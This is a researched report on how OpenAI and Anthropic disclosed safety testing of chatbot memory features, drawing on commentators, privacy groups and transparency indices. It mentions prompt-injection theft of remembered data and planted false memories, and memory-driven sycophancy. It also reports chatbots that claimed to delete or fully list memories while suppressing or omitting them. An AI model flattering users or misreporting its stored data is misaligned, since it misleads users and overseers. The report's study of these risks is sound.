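| 24 November 2025 | Shopping research | Drew on past conversations and memory |
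| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks | Not stated in the launch entry |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots, agents that run continuously | Memory mentioned in an October entry |

Pulse launched ten weeks after the agent card. It delivered summaries and wasn't presented as a tool for taking actions on websites, so an attack on it might have done less damage. But it worked while the user slept and couldn't supervise it. The launch entry warned that suggestions might be irrelevant but didn't mention prompt injection.

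ChatGPT agent is no longer available. Its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work. The page still lists confirmations, monitoring and watch mode as safeguards but doesn't mention disabling memory. OpenAI may have turned memory on before it retired the agent, or may just have shortened the list.

It is also unclear how much of a user's memory ChatGPT Work can use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* confirms that a Work chat can use a project's context, which may not be the same as the user's memory profile. The evidence for dots is clearer. On 28 October 2026 OpenAI wrote that a dot people text shares "the same memory" as their dot in the app. By then, at the latest, OpenAI had released an agent with memory, its own cloud computer and access to connected apps.

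The safety tests OpenAI published for dots in September would count as a follow-up to the July 2025 decision only if they covered the theft of remembered data or the planting of false memories. The same applies to any tests published for ChatGPT Work.

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to all logged-in users. This optional setting limits access to the web and outside services to reduce the risk of data theft. It also restricts agent mode, so it doesn't solve the problem for someone who wants an agent with memory. On the same day, OpenAI began doubling the memory capacity of Plus and Pro accounts.

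A protection that applies "at launch" can end without anyone correcting the system card. Reviewers should record the protection with its date and look for a later document whenever the product changes or is replaced. That document should state when memory was turned on, whether the agent can read it, write to it or both, and the results of a new test. For this test, OpenAI could put invented personal details in a memory profile and repeat its attacks on the complete product. It could then count how often the details reached an outsider and how often a false memory remained in the next conversation.

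## How outside observers judged the disclosures

Some outside observers examined memory itself, while others graded a company or its main model. A company can be open about its models in general and still publish little about memory, so a good general grade could falsely reassure readers about a feature the graders never examined.

### Memory: Willison on hidden and visible profiles

Simon Willison's opinion of ChatGPT's memory changed with its design. In February 2024 he called saved memories "delightfully simple" because he could list the notes and delete any he disliked. In May 2025 he objected to the chat-history profile because it put text about him into the model's input without his explicit permission or control. His complaint was about transparency and control, and he didn't claim that the profile made ChatGPT's answers dangerous.

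Willison had worried that a silly request, such as asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus, would have too much influence on later chats. After reading the profile, he conceded that the model had selected quite well what to keep. He had wanted memory confined to a project, and when OpenAI released that in August 2025, he wrote that it looked like exactly what he had described.

Willison preferred Claude's approach. He could see each search of his old chats on screen, and he liked that users could read and edit the memory summary Anthropic introduced in September 2025. His subscription didn't include the summary yet, so he was relying on Anthropic's description of it.

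When a model gets stuck on a programming bug, Willison starts a new chat to get rid of its mistakes, and he had feared that memory would bring them back. He was reassured to learn from Shlok Khemani's work that ChatGPT's record of recent chats contained the user's messages but not the replies, which reduces that risk. But Bensal and colleagues later found that memory software that drops the assistant's replies can keep a user's mistake and lose the correction. Leaving out the replies may therefore help a programmer but harm someone with a false belief about her medicine. Showing users their profiles wouldn't reveal which effect is more common.

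Other writers spread Willison's criticism but added no evidence beyond his own experience as a user. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, urged readers to read Willison's account in full, and Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) retold his story of the dog in the pelican costume.

In March 2026 Willison noticed that Anthropic's tool for importing memories from other chatbots was just a prompt. Users paste it into their old chatbot, which is supposed to list every stored memory word for word and confirm that the list is complete. Outsiders can use the same prompt to inspect a profile, though a model may omit memories and still confirm that the list is complete.

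### Memory: Anthropic's instructions to Claude

In October 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz assessed the instructions Anthropic gave Claude along with its new memory, using a copy another user supplied. He mainly asked whether the instructions were good, rather than whether Anthropic had disclosed enough about its tests.

The first part covered everyday use. Claude was to use remembered facts as if it simply knew them, and only when they were relevant. It could adjust to the user's technical knowledge, job and preferred style. It was to ignore sensitive details unless the user asked it to use them or it needed them to answer safely.

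Anthropic also instructed Claude never to apply memories that discouraged honest feedback, critical thinking or constructive criticism. Mowshowitz loved this rule. It would help the kindergarten teacher who wants to open a café. Claude should disregard her request for encouraging answers without lists of risks, but it could still take her two children into account. The rule shows what Anthropic wanted Claude to do, not how often Claude did it.

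The second part was about emotional boundaries. Claude had to be "especially careful" not to let users become emotionally attached to it, dependent on it or inappropriately familiar with it. It had to keep a professional emotional distance, without implying familiarity or mirroring the user's emotions. It also had to watch for "dependency indicators", such as a user saying that talking to Claude helped.

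Mowshowitz thought this part was terrible and likely to damage many kinds of conversations. He argued that someone who says talking helps is usually just grateful, and he doubted that people with a real problem would put it that way. If Claude became colder in response, it could withdraw support just when it was being useful. He also said it was untrue that Claude "can only serve as an AI assistant". He thought instructions that conflicted with the model's other goals would make conversations worse, and might be bad for Claude if its welfare matters.

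He considered the boundaries unnecessary as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least sycophantic models, while GPT-4o had been among the most, and he thought Anthropic's customers differed from OpenAI's. Claude's chats also had a length limit. If Anthropic needed a safeguard, he wanted it to use a classifier, a separate program that flags risky chats, so that the safeguard wouldn't affect other conversations.

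Mowshowitz added that Claude could explain what was wrong with the instructions if anyone asked. That is weak evidence, because a model asked about a flaw may simply agree with the person asking.

He didn't expect a disaster, partly because users could turn memory off. He acknowledged that he was assuming nothing seriously troubling would happen if Anthropic removed the boundaries, and that insiders might know more.

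### The case for emotional distance

Anthropic knew more about its own tests, which had found that some of Claude's responses with memory needed refinement. It didn't publicly link those findings to the boundary instructions, so the findings don't show that the instructions were necessary, though they make it harder to assume there was no problem to fix.

Two of Mowshowitz's arguments are also weaker when memory is on. A length limit ends one chat, but a memory summary can carry that chat's contents into the next. A model that is rarely sycophantic without memory may also become much more sycophantic with it, as the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Bensal and colleagues' tests. Those tests used other companies' memory software, however.

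Therapists keep a distance partly to prevent clients from depending on them too much, and early dependence may sound a lot like gratitude. But a therapist has training and sees the client's face, while Claude has only text to go on. A sudden change to a formal tone could also upset a user who has nobody else to talk to.

Anthropic could test this by giving Claude the same remembered histories with and without the boundary instructions. Some histories would show a user gradually giving up friends for the chatbot, and others a user who was merely thankful. Graders could then count how often the instructions led Claude to encourage the withdrawing users to seek human company, and how often they made it needlessly cold to the thankful ones.

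Anthropic publishes standing instructions for Claude's app in *System Prompts*, which lists generating memory from chat history among the settings Claude can suggest. This is useful to outsiders, but a reviewer also needs the text Claude receives only when memory is on.

### Memory: privacy researchers on the limits of control

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, examined personalised chatbots in *It's (Getting) Personal* in May 2025. Sampson and Bogen (2025) noted that ChatGPT's users could ask what it remembered and request changes, but argued that such controls don't prevent every harm. For example, a user might tell a chatbot about an illness to learn about its symptoms, but not want the illness to affect advertisements or answers to unrelated questions. Deleting the memory would also prevent the use she wanted, so she needs a way to limit what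 the chatbot uses the information for.

Sampson and Bogen also described systems that compress a user's behaviour into a long string of numbers, which is hard to explain or make editable. ChatGPT's 2025 profile was apparently ordinary text. If so, OpenAI could have shown it to users without solving that problem.

That summer Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, reported in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that memory controls behaved unpredictably in its tests. She wrote that some systems deleted a memory on request. At other times, a system's replies suggested that it had removed a memory, but further questioning revealed that it was only suppressing the information.

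Bogen gave no failure rate and didn't identify which product produced which result, so this finding doesn't show how common the problem was. A reader tried to reproduce it with ChatGPT and could not. There may also be an innocent explanation. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a deleted fact could come back from an old conversation. A chatbot's own account of what it has stored is also unreliable. A better test would delete both the saved memory and the original chat, check the settings page, and then look for the fact in later answers.

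Bogen's broader criticism is more relevant to safety testing. She argued that testers typically consider a model alone or together with its tools, while the risks of personalised systems also depend on the information they have accumulated about a user. In her view, this dependence undermines basic assumptions about how to run safety tests. Later experiments support her by showing that the same model can become much more sycophantic when it receives a memory profile. But her essay criticises the usual approach and doesn't examine individual system cards to establish what each company tested.

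In April 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* counted five uses of "You're in control" in OpenAI's documentation about memory. It contrasted them with Zannettou's finding that ChatGPT had created nearly all the memory entries in the sample without being asked. The contrast is fair but doesn't prove the promise false, because users could still delete those entries afterwards, even though they had much less control over what ChatGPT saved.

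CJR misreported one figure from the same study, saying that 28 per cent of the entries contained sensitive personal data under European law. Zannettou's figure was for personal data of any kind, a much broader category that includes ordinary names.

Among consumer groups, Common Sense Media did the most to test how memory affects safety. Its finding that Claude could lose track of a crisis in a new chat concerns the memory feature rather than its documentation.

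### General: Georgetown's brief on the GPT-4o failure

Four former US government technologists reviewed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They criticised OpenAI for releasing the update after expert testers had raised doubts, and for having no test that tracked sycophancy. They also noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them.

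That judgement was reasonable on 30 July. In August, OpenAI included sycophancy tests in the GPT-5 system card, so the criticism of its disclosures needs updating. The tests were OpenAI's own, so they are not independent verification.

The brief doesn't discuss memory, although OpenAI's second account of the failure did. The brief's timeline includes a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, but omits that ChatGPT gained chat-history memory the same day. The brief doesn't connect the reported cuts to the memory launch, so the shared date is not evidence that OpenAI tested memory too little.

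The brief's open questions would still be useful in a review of memory. They include which measurements OpenAI used, what result it required before a launch, who approved the release, and how it told users afterwards that they had received harmful responses. Memory also raises the question of what stayed in users' profiles, because restoring the old model would not necessarily have removed any flattering conclusions ChatGPT had added during those few days.

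### General: the AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT agent

The 2025 AI Agent Index, hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes AI agents in a standard format. Its entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has a "memory architecture" field, which covers how a product stores information but not whether the developer tested how that information affects safety.

The entry also contradicts itself. Its memory architecture section says the agent can access chat history and a store of memories, but its safeguards section says OpenAI disabled memory at launch. Both could be true at different times, because the entry lists GPT-5.1 among the available models and so describes the product some months after its July 2025 launch. The compilers may instead have used a description of ChatGPT's ordinary memory. The entry doesn't date the two statements separately, so readers can't tell from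 it whether or when OpenAI turned memory on for the agent.

The entry lists risks that OpenAI evaluated, including attempts to get round safeguards, false statements, bias, weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. None of these is specific to memory, and the entry gives the agent no overall grade.

### General: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of AI academics and governance experts used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies (Fortune, 2025). The panel therefore had some information that ordinary readers lacked but depended on what the companies chose to share.

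The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covered nine companies. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported these as a C+ for Anthropic and a C for the other two.

The 37 indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None is specifically about memory or product changes between model releases, though an individual indicator could touch on either. Anyone who cites a grade as evidence about memory should therefore identify the indicator that supports it.

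The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed OpenAI first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The ranking doesn't establish whether any of those tests involved remembered information, since a company can run many more tests than its rivals and run all of them on accounts with no saved memories. eWeek cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in real products.

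### General: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Anthropic received 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, and the average was about 41.

Every indicator has a public name and short definition, and memory appears in none of them. Several indicators are closely related to memory, but a company could satisfy each of them without testing it.

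| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | How it could miss memory |
|---|---|---|
| Risks evaluation | Tests of the model's risks, run before release and published with it | Memory may arrive months after the model |
| Change log | A record of changes to the model | Memory changes the software around the model |
| System prompt | The default prompt for at least one way of using the model | Remembered text differs for each user |
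| Data retention and deletion policy | How long the company keeps data and how it deletes it | The policy covers storage, not the effect on answers |
| Internal product and service mitigations | Defences against attacks on the company's own products | The defences need not cover planted memories |

The index also assesses one main model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists them as o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google. Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, nearly three months before its chatbot gained any persistent memory, so tests published with that model could not have covered the finished memory feature, however openly Anthropic reported them.

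Under the published definitions, a company could score 100 without ever comparing its chatbot's answers with memory on and off. Adding an indicator for this comparison would help reviewers, but it would change the total by only one point, so they would need to check that indicator's result separately.

A low score doesn't prove that a company disclosed little about memory either. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI had revealed significantly more than Anthropic on some subjects outside the index, such as the mental health effects of its products. They cited the October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, which is directly relevant to how ChatGPT treats people in distress but didn't correspond to a specific indicator.

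OpenAI earned a point for its policy on retaining and deleting data, one of only two indicators on which it scored and Anthropic didn't. Anthropic had not made clear how a deletion request would affect the data used to train current and future models. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore doesn't show that it was more open about remembered data either.

Who wrote each company's report also affected the scores. OpenAI and Google wrote their own for the 2025 index, while Wan and colleagues prepared Anthropic's and the company commented on it. Across all 13 companies, the reports companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high on average as those the researchers prepared, partly because companies used them to disclose information that was not previously public. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into taking part.

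### What developers can reasonably leave out

A launch post can link to a longer technical document, as Google's January 2026 announcement of Personal Intelligence did. So although a table of failure rates would put off many people who read a launch post to learn what a feature does, that doesn't explain why a company publishes no results anywhere.

Security is a better reason to withhold some details, and OpenAI kept the methods of outside attacks on ChatGPT agent secret for that reason. It hardly applies to sycophancy, because publishing how often memory makes a chatbot agree with a user's mistake would do little to help an attacker.

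There is also an argument for hiding memory profiles from the people they describe. Willison quoted Mikhail Parakhin's account of adding memory to Microsoft's Bing. The team first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but users objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. Hiding profiles avoids insulting users, but it also prevents them from correcting false descriptions that may continue to affect the answers they get.
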